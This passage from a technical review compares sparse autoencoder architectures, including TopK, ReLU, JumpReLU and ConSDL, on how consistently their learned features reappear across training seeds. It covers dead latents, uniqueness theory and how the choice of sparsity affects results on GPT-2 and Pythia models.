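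At an L0 of about 60, 3 in 1,000 ReLU latents were unstable, compared with 98 in 1,000 for TopK, although ReLU explained less of the variance. TopK and BatchTopK gave almost identical results. Gerasimov and colleagues take this to mean that the fixed limit on active latents causes the instability, whether it applies to each token or to a whole batch.

Unlike Song and colleagues, they did not compare the architectures at their most consistent settings, but the table allows a rough version of that comparison. TopK's highest stable share is 0.619, at k = 32. ReLU and HierarchicalTopK still do clearly better, while JumpReLU's highest share, 0.624, is practically the same. JumpReLU therefore has an advantage over TopK only at higher L0, where TopK becomes less stable.

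The number of seeds introduces some uncertainty, because the main TopK setting used 96 but Gerasimov and colleagues do not state how many they used for the other architectures. In their comparison of widths, TopK SAEs of the same size on the same layer had lower shares of both unstable (0.080) and stable (0.447) latents than in the architecture comparison. Using fewer seeds in the architecture comparison would produce this pattern. A latent with a 90% chance of reappearing in any other run has about a 3% chance of qualifying as stable with 95 other runs, but a 35% chance with ten, even though it must then reappear in all ten. With fewer runs, unreliable latents also qualify as unstable more easily.

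The stable share of TopK differs by 7.5 percentage points between the two comparisons. Whatever the cause, this suggests that a difference between architectures means little unless it is larger than about 7.5 points. ReLU's lead of 29 points and HierarchicalTopK's lead of 19 points at similar L0 are much larger, but JumpReLU's lead of 10 points is only slightly larger.

### Replacing the encoder with sparse coding

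All the architectures so far calculate their activations in a single pass through the encoder. *Beyond SAEs*, published in October 2026, tests whether this makes dictionaries less consistent. Finding the best sparse activations for an input, given a dictionary, is an optimisation problem, and one matrix multiplication followed by a simple cut-off can only approximate the solution. If the approximation is poor, training adjusts the dictionary using the wrong activations.

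An SAE's encoder can be inaccurate even when its dictionary is almost correct. In a test on synthetic data with 3,072 known features, ReLU and TopK SAEs both recovered the features almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. But the correlation between their activations and the true ones was only 0.83 for ReLU and 0.86 for TopK. Keeping each dictionary fixed and solving for each input's activations, instead of using the encoder, raised the correlations to 0.98 for ReLU and 0.95 for TopK.

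The study's own method, ConSDL (Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning), has no encoder. Each training step has three parts:

1. For each input x, an iterative solver looks for the non-negative activations z that minimise ½‖x − Dz − d‖² + λΣzᵢ.
2. A second round of optimisation adjusts the non-zero activations without the penalty, to reverse the shrinkage it causes.
3. With the activations held fixed, the method updates the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error. An extra penalty discourages latents that are active on the same input from pointing in similar directions.

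*Beyond SAEs* compares ConSDL with six SAEs, two of them new to this comparison. MP-SAE uses matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time, each chosen to explain what the previous ones left unexplained. iSAE is a TopK variant that allows negative activations and penalizes dictionaries in which different sparse combinations give nearly the same output. The table shows the results with 6,144 latents and an L0 of about 64. It includes CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, because the ranking is different for that model.

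| Method | Average decoder cosine, GPT-2 | Activation correlation, GPT-2 | Usable latents, GPT-2 | Average decoder cosine, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConSDL | 0.89 | 0.84 | 100% | 0.82 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 95% | 0.66 |
| MP-SAE | 0.86 | 0.56 | 79% | 0.75 |
| iSAE | 0.80 | 0.47 | 100% | 0.80 |
| TopK | 0.78 | 0.74 | 100% | 0.74 |
| BatchTopK | 0.78 | 0.76 | 100% | 0.62 |
| Matryoshka | 0.66 | 0.67 | 100% | 0.40 |

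The average decoder cosine is essentially PW-MCC. The activation correlation measures whether matched latents fire on the same inputs with similar strength. *Beyond SAEs* abbreviates this correlation as MCC, which is easy to confuse with the MCC in PW-MCC. A latent is usable if it is neither dead nor a near-copy of another.

On GPT-2, ConSDL and an ordinary ReLU SAE score the same on both measures of agreement. ConSDL's advantage there is that it has no near-copies, while the ReLU SAE has 288. Near-copies can raise the average cosine, but they make up only 5% of the ReLU SAE's dictionary, so they are unlikely to explain its lead of 0.11 over TopK. They are a more serious problem for MP-SAE, where they make up 21% of the dictionary. MP-SAE's low activation correlation also shows that two runs can learn similar directions and still use them differently.

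*Beyond SAEs* gave ReLU and ConSDL a small advantage in how it chose their settings. TopK and its variants fix L0 through k, but ReLU and ConSDL control it indirectly. The paper therefore considered all ReLU and ConSDL settings within 15% of the target L0 and picked the one with the highest product of decoder cosine and usable share for each. However, its seeds changed the data order as well as the initial weights, so the high scores of ReLU and ConSDL come from a harder test than the other three studies used.

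ReLU's result also depends heavily on the setting. On the same layer of GPT-2, with 12,288 latents and an L0 of about 30, 59% of the ReLU latents died and the average cosine fell to 0.42, while TopK scored 0.80. Across all 36 combinations of model, width and sparsity, ReLU averaged 0.74, TopK 0.73 and ConSDL 0.84. The main reason to choose ConSDL is therefore that it stays near the top in most settings, even if it doesn't beat the best SAE in every one.

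Removing the encoder is not enough to produce a consistent dictionary. In a test on Pythia-160M, sparse coding alone left 9,767 of the 12,288 latents dead and scored 0.29. Adding the second round of optimisation eliminated the dead latents and raised the score to 0.84, but with 3,191 near-copies. The similarity penalty then removed the near-copies but lowered the score to 0.81. A researcher who implements only sparse coding could get a less consistent dictionary than an ordinary SAE would give.

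ConSDL is also slow. With 6,144 latents on Pythia-160M, training took 5.3 microseconds per token, compared with 0.6 for TopK, and calculating activations afterwards took about 20 times as long as with TopK. The extra time may be acceptable for a small model if the dictionary has to be reproducible. *Beyond SAEs* did not test ConSDL on any model with billions of parameters, and there is no evidence yet that the benefit holds at that scale.

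Archetypal SAEs, which tie each latent to typical examples in the training data, are also meant to improve consistency, but both 2026 comparisons that considered them left them out. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from them on text activations, and *Beyond SAEs* reports failing to get stable results. They were originally tested on image models, so they remain unproven for language models.

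### Where the studies agree and where they conflict

The table below compares each architecture's score with TopK's in the same study. The *Beyond SAEs* results are for 6,144 latents and an L0 of about 64. Differences given in points are in the stable share, and the others are in the average cosine.

| Architecture | Less consistent than TopK | About the same | More consistent than TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
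| BatchTopK | Song and colleagues (−0.05 on both models); *Beyond SAEs* on CLIP (−0.12) | Gerasimov and colleagues; *Beyond SAEs* on GPT-2 | |
| Matryoshka | Song and colleagues (−0.19 and −0.21); *Beyond SAEs* (−0.12 on GPT-2, −0.34 on CLIP) | | |
| HierarchicalTopK | | | Gerasimov and colleagues (+19 points) |
| JumpReLU | Song and colleagues (−0.32 on Pythia-160M, −0.05 on Gemma-2-2B) | | Gerasimov and colleagues (+10 points) |
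| Gated | Song and colleagues (−0.08 and −0.09) | | Paulo and Belrose |
| ReLU with L1 | Song and colleagues (−0.34 and −0.22); *Beyond SAEs* on CLIP (−0.08) | | Paulo and Belrose; Gerasimov and colleagues (+29 points); *Beyond SAEs* on GPT-2 (+0.11) |

In these comparisons, BatchTopK is never meaningfully more consistent than TopK. The two are about equally consistent on GPT-2, and BatchTopK is sometimes worse elsewhere. Consistency is therefore little reason to choose BatchTopK, though it may still be worth using because it can activate more latents on complicated tokens.

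Results on nested designs seem to conflict mostly because "nested" refers to two different designs. A Matryoshka SAE nests the dictionary, so each latent has a fixed place in the order. HierarchicalTopK nests the latents selected on each token, ordered by activation strength, so a latent's place can change between tokens. The available scores favour HierarchicalTopK, but only Gerasimov and colleagues tested it, and only on one layer of GPT-2. They suggest that it is more stable because a dictionary that has to work at several sparsity levels has fewer equally good alternatives. That argument seems to apply to Matryoshka SAEs too, so their low scores are surprising. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite work in which imposing an order on the latents improved consistency, so a fixed order probably doesn't reduce consistency by itself.

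The two studies may have trained different versions of JumpReLU. Gerasimov and colleagues say that theirs includes an L1-style penalty, while Song and colleagues trained theirs towards a target L0. The two studies also compared JumpReLU with TopK at different sparsity levels. On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues used TopK at k = 20, and Gerasimov and colleagues also found no real advantage for JumpReLU at low L0. That could explain why JumpReLU did not beat TopK in the study by Song and colleagues, but not why it scored 0.32 lower.

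Either ReLU or TopK can score higher on synthetic data. In Song and colleagues' test with 16 known features, TopK recovered the true dictionary with a score of 0.97 and ReLU with 0.63. The test suited TopK well because k was set to 3, the true number of active features. *Beyond SAEs* used 9,216 known features and measured agreement between seeds. When all features were equally common, ReLU scored 0.62 and TopK 0.15, which is about what random dictionaries would score. When a few features were very common and most were rare, TopK scored 0.43 and ReLU 0.20, although the ReLU SAE had about twice as many active latents in that comparison.

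The choice of language model can't fully explain the conflicting results, because the sharpest conflict is on a single model, Pythia-160M. *Beyond SAEs* tested the layer after the one Song and colleagues used, with the same number of tokens, the same learning rate and nearly the same measure, but with 6,144 latents instead of 16,384. The studies agree closely on TopK, which scored 0.81 at k = 32 in *Beyond SAEs* and 0.818 at k = 20 in Song and colleagues' study. For ReLU, *Beyond SAEs* reports 0.89 at an L0 of 34, while Song and colleagues' best score was 0.474.

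## Why studies disagree about whether ReLU or TopK is more consistent

Dead latents are the most likely reason ReLU scored so low in the study by Song and colleagues. When few of its latents die, ReLU is usually more consistent across seeds than TopK, probably because its L1 penalty leaves fewer equally good dictionaries for training to reach. The evidence for the dead-latent explanation is stronger than for the L1 explanation, and nobody has tested either directly.

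### How dead latents lower a score

To see how much dead latents can lower an average, suppose that 40% of the latents in each of two SAEs are dead and have an average cosine of 0.1 with their partners, roughly what random vectors would get. The other 60% are live and average 0.75. The score for the whole dictionary is then

0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.49

This is close to the 0.474 that Song and colleagues reported for ReLU on Pythia-160M, even though the live latents in the example agree fairly well.

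Dead latents also seem to have lowered the score of the ReLU SAE on GPT-2 in *Beyond SAEs* that lost 59% of its latents and scored 0.42. If the dead latents averaged between 0.10 and 0.14, the live ones must have averaged between 0.82 and 0.88, so they would have agreed slightly better than TopK's latents, which averaged 0.80.

By the same rough arithmetic, about 48% of Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionary would have to be dead to bring the average down to 0.474, assuming the live latents agreed as well as TopK's (0.818) and the dead ones matched at 0.1. Song and colleagues don't report how many latents are dead, but they do report many ReLU latents that fire very rarely. These also agree poorly, so the share of completely dead latents could be well below half.

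The ReLU SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues can't have had thousands of dead latents, because only 0.3% of their latents (about 49 of 16,384) were unstable at an L0 of 62. A latent that died early would almost always count as unstable, since an untrained direction almost never reaches a cosine similarity of 0.7 with any latent in another run. A latent that died late might keep a direction that other runs also found, so more than 49 could have been dead.

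Leaving dead latents out of the average can make an SAE look more consistent than it is. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights, which kills many latents. Two runs of one such SAE, trained on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, shared 12.5% of all latents but 22.5% of live ones. On Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the shared fraction among live TopK latents from under 2% to about 35%. But at k = 40 the penalty left only 1,699 of the 16,384 latents alive, so the number of shared latents rose much less than the fraction did, from under 330 to about 600.

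Latents that stay live also tend to fire often, and latents that fire often are more consistent across seeds in every architecture that Song and colleagues examined. A consistency score computed only on live latents is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many there are.

### What else differed between the studies

Song and colleagues compared each architecture at its most consistent sparsity setting, not at equal L0 or equal reconstruction. This makes the size of the gap hard to interpret, but it can't explain why ReLU scored so low. On Pythia-160M, ReLU scored no higher than 0.474 at any of the six penalties tested, and its best result came from the strongest penalty.

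This also counts against the simplest version of the dead-latent explanation. A strong L1 penalty pushes activations towards zero and can kill latents, so a weaker penalty should leave more of them alive and raise the score, but the score didn't rise. Either ReLU latents died at every penalty, perhaps because of another part of the training recipe, or the weaker penalties lowered agreement in some other way.

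In the results of Gerasimov and colleagues, ReLU with an L0 of 91 and TopK with k = 32 reconstructed almost equally well, explaining 85.6% and 86.2% of the variance. The unstable share was 0.6% for ReLU and 5.3% for TopK, and the stable shares were 76% and 62%. ReLU used almost three times as many active latents, but worse reconstruction does not explain its greater consistency. JumpReLU with an L0 of 93 and TopK with k = 80 both explained 90.2% of the variance, with unstable shares of 3.8% and 11.8%.

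The studies also used different methods to revive dead latents. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that TopK needs such a method because a latent that is never among the k largest receives no gradient, so it can't recover without something like an auxiliary loss. Song and colleagues trained TopK without an auxiliary loss and still found few dead latents. Adding the loss would probably have helped TopK or made no difference, so its absence can't explain why TopK was more consistent in their study.

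The auxiliary loss may matter more for ReLU. Gerasimov and colleagues describe one as part of their general training setup, applied to any latent that has been inactive for more than 20 batches, or about 164,000 tokens. If they also used it for the ReLU SAEs, it would help explain why so few ReLU latents were unstable, but they don't report a ReLU run without it.

The two groups also treated the length of decoder vectors differently. Gerasimov and colleagues held every decoder vector at length one during training. Song and colleagues left the lengths of their ReLU decoder vectors free and used the penalty

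λ Σ zⱼ‖dⱼ‖

where dⱼ is the decoder vector of latent j and zⱼ its activation. Rescaling a latent leaves this penalty unchanged, just as it does the reconstruction. Any solution with free lengths therefore has an equivalent with unit lengths and the same loss, so the best dictionaries point in the same directions under both recipes.

Decoder normalization and initialization can still affect how training proceeds, and in small experiments such details have had large effects. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* trained L1 SAEs on MNIST and compared a basic recipe with one that initialized the decoder as the transpose of the encoder and kept the decoder vectors at length one. The share of latents with a neighbour above 0.7 similarity in another run rose from 4% to 48%, but the share whose encoders also matched rose only from 0% to 1.7%. Because both details changed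 together, the experiment can't separate the effect of decoder length from that of the starting weights.

The remaining differences between the studies are weaker explanations. *Beyond SAEs* measured average cosine after one-to-one matching, as Song and colleagues did, and still found ReLU more consistent than TopK on both GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. Using an average instead of a threshold therefore doesn't reverse the ranking. The nearest-neighbour rule of Gerasimov and colleagues lets many near-copies match the same latent, but this can't be the only reason ReLU leads, because it also leads under one-to-one matching.

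Training length and position in the model can't explain much either, since they were nearly the same for the two conflicting results on Pythia-160M. Width is a more plausible explanation, because the SAEs of Song and colleagues had more than twice as many latents as those in *Beyond SAEs*. The GPT-2 SAE that lost 59% of its latents was also twice as wide as the one that did well, though it was sparser too. But Gerasimov and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with 16,384 latents and found almost no unstable ones, so width isn't enough by itself to make latents unstable.

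### Does exact sparsity force a unique dictionary?

Song and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to expect TopK to be consistent. It rests on the spark condition, which says that two different sparse combinations of decoder vectors never give the same output. Call a list of activations k-sparse if at most k of its entries are non-zero. A dictionary D satisfies the condition at sparsity k if, for any two k-sparse lists z and z′,

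Dz = Dz′ only when z = z′

The condition is named after the spark of a matrix, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If Dz = Dz′, then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. The condition therefore holds exactly when the spark is greater than 2k. Any m + 1 vectors in m dimensions are dependent, so the condition requires k to be at most m/2. For Pythia-160M, where m = 768, the limit is 384. Song and colleagues swept k up to 640, where no dictionary can satisfy the condition.

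The theorem itself is adapted from a 2015 result by Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer. For a dictionary of n latents, it says that there is a set of

k · C(n, k)²

k-sparse activation lists that pins the dictionary down, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of n. Suppose two dictionaries both satisfy the spark condition, and both reproduce the data generated from this set exactly, using k-sparse activations. Then they are identical up to the order and scale of their columns. Two TopK runs that met these requirements would have to agree perfectly.

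The set has 940,800 members with 16 latents and k = 3, and about 10¹³³ with 16,384 latents and k = 20, the setting that scored best on Pythia-160M. The SAE in that setting was trained on 5 × 10⁸ tokens. A smaller set may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

To connect the theorem to a trained SAE, Song and colleagues use a round-trip condition, which holds if decoding any k-sparse list z to Dz and then encoding Dz always returns z. This implies the spark condition, because if two different k-sparse lists z and z′ decoded to the same output, the encoder would have to return both z and z′ for a single input, which is impossible.

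They then show that an SAE satisfies the round-trip condition if it reconstructs its training data with zero error and if every possible k-sparse list is the encoding of some training input. No finite dataset can meet the second requirement exactly, because the activations can take infinitely many values.

An ordinary SAE can't pass the round-trip test exactly when k is 2 or more. Any two latents might be active together, so each encoder row would have to respond to its own decoder vector and be perpendicular to all the others. At most m latents can do this in m dimensions, and an SAE has more than m latents. Its dictionary can still satisfy the spark condition, but the test can't establish that it does. In practice, Song and colleagues ask only for an approximate round trip, and they treat high agreement on language models as evidence of approximate consistency, not as a consequence of the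 theorem.

Reconstruction is also far from exact, even in favourable conditions. In *Beyond SAEs*, the TopK SAE that recovered 3,072 synthetic features almost perfectly still explained only 81% of the variance, or 92% when optimised activations replaced the encoder's. Gerasimov and colleagues' main TopK SAEs explained 89% on GPT-2. The theorem applies only to exact reconstruction, so it doesn't limit how far two dictionaries can differ when 11% of the variance is unexplained.

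The spark condition can fail if several features lie in a small subspace. Three vectors in the same plane are always linearly dependent, so a dictionary that contains them has a spark of at most 3 and fails the condition for k of 2 or more. Gerasimov and colleagues tested such a case by training TopK SAEs on 32-dimensional data generated from 80 features with unrestricted directions and 20 features confined to one plane, with 8 features active at a time. The 80 unrestricted features reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25.

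The unstable latents of real SAEs are much less confined, with an effective dimension still around 60% of the full space. The experiment therefore shows that crowding features into a subspace can cause instability, but it doesn't show that crowding causes most of the instability in language models.

Even if there is a unique best dictionary, SAEs may disagree because training may not find it. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove that an SAE trained on all the data and one trained on a random part of it will converge to the same features as the data grows, assuming that all the best solutions share the same features and that training approaches a best solution. The spark argument addresses only the first assumption, but the features could depend on the random starting weights if either assumption fails.

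The argument also does not show that TopK is more consistent than ReLU. It gives sufficient conditions for TopK and leaves open whether L1-trained SAEs have guarantees of their own, which Song and colleagues say would require new techniques to prove. In *Position*, a preprint of the same work, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) made the stronger claim that TopK's training objective directly optimises for the theorem's requirements. In the published version, they claim only that TopK SAEs can be consistent if they meet those requirements.

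### What the synthetic tests favour

Song and colleagues designed their synthetic test, in which TopK scored 0.97 and ReLU 0.63, to check this theory. Each of the 50,000 data points combined three randomly chosen features, and the SAEs had exactly as many latents as the data had features. ReLU's score reached 0.72 during training and then fell.

This is a poor test of ReLU because the features' coefficients came from a Gaussian distribution, so half of them were negative. A ReLU latent can't subtract its decoder vector, so a ReLU SAE with the true dictionary could exactly represent only the one in eight data points whose three coefficients were all positive. The TopK encoder in the paper's proof returns signed values. If the one in the experiment did too, TopK could represent all of the data. Activations in most trained SAEs are non-negative, so TopK's advantage here would not carry over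 to language models.

*Beyond SAEs* used positive coefficients and 768-dimensional data, with about 60 features active per point and all features equally common. The table gives the average cosine between the learned and true dictionaries as the number of features grows.

| Features in the data | ReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

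ReLU scores about the same as TopK on the smallest dictionary and clearly better on the next two. On the largest, TopK scores close to what random vectors would, and ReLU does not do much better. This test is also biased, though more mildly, because each feature was active independently of the others. The number of active features therefore varied from point to point, typically by about 8 in either direction, while TopK always used 60.

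The two tests therefore can't show which architecture is better on real activations, where a few features are common and most are rare. In *Beyond SAEs*, ReLU lost its lead when the synthetic data had the same imbalance.

### Why TopK might depend more on its seed

If ReLU really is more consistent when its latents stay alive, TopK must be more sensitive to its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose suggest this is because the TopK function is discontinuous, which could let very small early differences lead training to different solutions. Unselected latents also receive no gradient, which might add to the effect because latents that happen to be selected early keep learning while the others don't.

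The comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues suggests that discontinuity isn't the main cause. JumpReLU also switches latents on and off abruptly, but at an L0 of about 60 it had a third as many unstable latents as TopK. HierarchicalTopK, which uses the same kind of cut-off as TopK, had fewer than a third as many.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead point to the number of nearly equivalent solutions. Several dictionaries often have about the same reconstruction error but different L1 penalties. In the earlier example of two features where one occurs only with the other, different TopK seeds can end at different values of δ, while an L1 penalty pushes every run towards δ = 1. This is because, with decoder vectors of length one, the total activation when both features are present is 1.41 at δ = 1 and 2 at δ = 0.

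That example also shows that sparse autoencoders can be consistent across seeds without being accurate. At δ = 1, the second latent represents the sum of the two features instead of the second feature alone, and every run would learn the same dictionary with this mixed latent.

This explanation accounts for more of the results than discontinuity does. It fits the stability of HierarchicalTopK and of the JumpReLU SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained with an L1-style penalty, but it doesn't fit the low scores of Matryoshka SAEs.

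An L1 penalty can then raise consistency by narrowing the choice between similar dictionaries, but it can also lower consistency by killing latents, because dead latents don't match anything in other runs. Which effect is larger would depend on the width, the strength of the penalty and whether training revives dead latents. This would explain why ReLU is the most consistent in one study and the least consistent in another, but it remains an inference, because no study has varied the penalty while keeping the number of live latents fixed.

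### Experiments that would decide

The dead-latent explanation would be easy to test by recomputing PW-MCC for Song and colleagues' existing SAEs on Pythia-160M, leaving out latents that never fire on a large sample of new text. If dead latents are the main cause, ReLU's score should rise from 0.474 to around TopK's 0.82 or higher. If it stays near 0.5, the explanation is wrong. The same test would be useful on Gemma-2-2B, where ReLU also scored below TopK, because the paper doesn't report how many latents died on that model.

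Finding out why the latents died requires new training runs. The most informative experiment would be to train ReLU and TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, each with and without an auxiliary loss, and with free and fixed decoder lengths. Comparing them once at equal L0 and once at equal explained variance would remove the effect of choosing each architecture's best setting. Each result should include the number of live latents and the number shared between runs, so that an architecture doesn't appear more consistent simply because it lost its rare latents.

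Adding a small L1 penalty to a TopK SAE while keeping k fixed could help separate the two explanations for TopK's seed dependence. The selection would be just as discontinuous, but the penalty would favour some of the otherwise equivalent dictionaries. A large rise in agreement across seeds without a rise in dead latents would support Gerasimov and colleagues' explanation. Little or no change in agreement would make the discontinuity proposed by Paulo and Belrose a more plausible cause.

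## Setting the target sparsity

Allowing more latents to be active at once usually makes SAEs less consistent across seeds, and in most published sweeps the sparsest setting was the most consistent. The sparsest setting isn't necessarily the best, though, because an SAE with too few active latents can learn the same wrong features from every seed.

### Agreement falls as L0 rises

The TopK SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 became less stable with each increase in k, from 32 to 48, 64 and 80. Over that range, the number of stable latents fell by about 2,000, out of 16,384 in total, and the number of unstable ones rose by about 1,100. The stable share fell by 5.9 percentage points between k = 32 and k = 48, but by only 2.3 between k = 64 and k = 80.

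The table compares this with the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs from the same study.

| Architecture | L0 | Unstable share | Stable share | Stable points lost per 10 extra active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 to 80 | 0.053 to 0.118 | 0.619 to 0.499 | 2.5 |
| ReLU with L1 | 62 to 91 | 0.003 to 0.006 | 0.810 to 0.764 | 1.6 |
| JumpReLU | 29 to 93 | 0.049 to 0.038 | 0.624 to 0.602 | 0.3 |

Between k = 64 and k = 80, TopK lost 1.4 points per ten extra active latents, about the same as ReLU. ReLU looks less sensitive across the full results, but its series starts at an L0 of 62 and so leaves out the lower values tested for TopK.

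JumpReLU hardly follows the trend. Its stable share fell by 2.2 points while its L0 tripled, and its unstable share was lowest in the middle of the range (0.034 at an L0 of 58). This may be because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold and activates only when its input exceeds it, whereas TopK has to activate k latents on every token, including simple tokens that need fewer. Nobody has tested whether this explains why JumpReLU's agreement across seeds changes so little.

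Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement between TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M fell as k rose, though they plot the trend without stating the values. They use this trend to argue that absorption is not the main cause of seed dependence, since absorption gets worse at low L0, where agreement between seeds was highest.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* tested much larger values of k on Pythia-70M, with 8,192 latents and three seeds. A latent counts as stable here if it has a match in both other runs, and as live if it fired at least 100 times on 1.31 million test tokens.

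| k | Latents that never fire | Stable share of all latents | Stable share of live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.2% | 64.2% | about 66% |
| 128 | 1.4% | 55.7% | about 62% |
| 256 | 69.3% | 3.4% | about 16% |

The live shares for k = 64 and k = 128 are estimates that assume every stable latent is live. On that assumption, latents that rarely or never fire account for more than half of the drop between these two settings. The matched latents also corresponded equally closely at both settings, with a median activation correlation of 0.90.

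Even the live latents rarely matched at k = 256, so dead latents can't explain the collapse. Lowering the similarity threshold, with a separate calculation for each k, raised the share of matches at k = 256 to only 12.6–15%, compared with 65.7–83.5% at smaller values of k. Training for longer, up to a billion tokens, didn't help either.

But k = 256 is an extreme setting for this model. Its activations have 512 dimensions, so 256 is the largest k at which the uniqueness theorem could apply. Only about 1,750 latents were live, so the average live latent fired on roughly one token in seven. The result is a good reason to avoid a k close to half the activation dimension, but it is little help in choosing between 20 and 80.

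### When k is too small, features merge

The earlier example of two perpendicular features, w₁ and w₂, shows how a smaller k can raise agreement while lowering accuracy. Suppose w₁ occurs alone on 40% of inputs, w₁ and w₂ occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the remaining 20%. The SAE has two latents and no bias terms.

With k = 2, as before, the correct dictionary is only one of many that reconstruct every input.

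With k = 1, the correct dictionary must leave out one feature whenever both occur, which gives an average squared error of 0.4. The only dictionary with no error, up to order and scale, consists of w₁ and (w₁ + w₂)/√2. Every run that trains successfully with k = 1 will therefore learn this merged dictionary, which an L1 penalty also favours.

The probabilities in this example come from a proof by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) in *Sparse but Wrong*. The proof shows that when two perpendicular features sometimes occur together and an SAE can activate only one latent, the SAE minimises its error by mixing the features. A second theorem shows that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum, so training moves away from it wherever it starts.

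They compared a trained SAE with the correct dictionary at an L0 of 5, using synthetic data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. Every latent in the trained SAE was a mixture of features, yet its error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary. When L0 was too high, at 18, many latents were still correct.

The mixing depends on which features occur together. In a smaller test with five features, latents absorbed a positive component of a feature that tended to occur with their own and a negative component of one that tended to be absent when their own was present. When features were uncorrelated, there was no mixing. These correlations are a property of the data, which all seeds share, so different runs plausibly make similar mistakes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test this, because they scored latents against the true features rather than against latents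 from other runs.

### When k is too large, runs have more ways to differ

Song and colleagues attribute instability at large k to near-duplicate latents. An SAE with more active latents than it needs can learn several similar versions of one feature, and small differences between runs then determine which versions are paired across runs.

This can happen in synthetic data, but it doesn't seem to explain the decline in language models. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* looked for near-duplicates at k = 64, 128 and 256 and found almost none, even among live latents.

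Gerasimov and colleagues attribute TopK's seed dependence to many dictionaries being about equally good. This explanation matches real SAEs better because it doesn't require near-duplicates. In the example above, the two latents are at least 45 degrees apart in every dictionary that fits at k = 2.

### Testing a wrong k on synthetic data

Song and colleagues tested what happens when k doesn't match the number of features in each data point. They generated 50,000 points in 8 dimensions from 40 known features, combining exactly 8 randomly chosen features in each point. They trained TopK SAEs with 40 latents at every even k from 2 to 16, with five runs per setting, and measured how well the latents matched the true features (GT-MCC).

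Recovery peaked at k = 8, the true sparsity, and fell sharply for smaller k and gently for larger k. The paper's explanation is that an SAE with too small a k must merge or ignore some features, while one with too large a k can still represent every feature but may add redundant latents.

The setting is a strange test of sparsity because, in 8 dimensions, any 8 linearly independent vectors can reproduce any point exactly if activations can be negative. A low reconstruction error at k = 8 is therefore almost no evidence that the dictionary is correct. The uniqueness theorem would require k to be at most 4. The peak must depend on how the encoder and the training process behave, and it may not occur at the true sparsity in other settings. The scores also had a limited range, because a random vector in 8 dimensions already has a cosine similarity of about 0.75 with the nearest of 40 others.

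Song and colleagues say that a k that is too small or too large lowers both recovery and agreement between runs, but the experiment they cite for this measured only recovery.

Two runs that both recover the true features well must also agree well with each other. If two latents from different runs each have a cosine of c with the same true feature, their cosine with each other is at least 2c² − 1. For c = 0.95 that is 0.80. For c = 0.7 it is slightly below zero, so poor recovery doesn't guarantee agreement. The two latents may deviate from the true feature in different directions or in the same one.

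In the synthetic tests in *Beyond SAEs*, agreement and recovery rose together, with a correlation of 0.90 for dictionaries. Those tests varied the method, the number of features and how unevenly the features occurred, but kept the true sparsity at about 60. They don't show that the two scores stay correlated when k is too small, where merged features could make them diverge.

The experiment's results for high k therefore carry over better than its results for low k. Recovery and agreement both tend to fall when k is too large, but when k is too small, recovery falls while agreement can rise or fall. Song and colleagues partly acknowledge this by listing high agreement with poor reconstruction as a sign that k is too low.

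### A steeper fall when the dictionary has spare latents

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an audit from July 2026, found that a large k can do much more damage. It trained SAEs on a small network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions. The network represented 22 of the features well and dropped the other 10. Each SAE had 128 latents. A feature counted as recovered if at least one latent had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.90 or more with it. The table gives averages over three seeds.

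| Method | L0 | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| L1 penalty 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| L1 penalty 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| L1 penalty 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| L1 penalty 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |

Choosing k by reconstruction error alone would give the worst dictionary here. Recovery at k = 13 is no better than chance, because 128 random directions in 8 dimensions would also pass the 0.90 test for about 11% of features.

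Each feature was present on only 5% of inputs, so on average about one of the 22 represented features was active. The audit doesn't test what happens when k is too small, because every k in the table is well above that average. It does show that a k several times the average can work perfectly, probably because the number of active features varies and k = 4 was enough for the represented features on more than 99% of inputs.

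The fall above k = 4 is much steeper than in the experiment by Song and colleagues. Their SAEs had one latent per feature, while these had nearly six per represented feature, which leaves many more latents free to learn something else. The two experiments also used different scores, and a latent that drops from 0.91 to 0.89 changes the recovery count but barely changes an average. The decline above the true sparsity therefore may not be gentle in an SAE with many spare latents.

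### The best k on language models

| Study | Model | Values of k tried | Most consistent k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 32, 48, 64, 80 | 32 |
| *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* | Pythia-70M | 64, 128, 256 | 64 |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 20, 40, 80, 160, 320, 640 | 20 |
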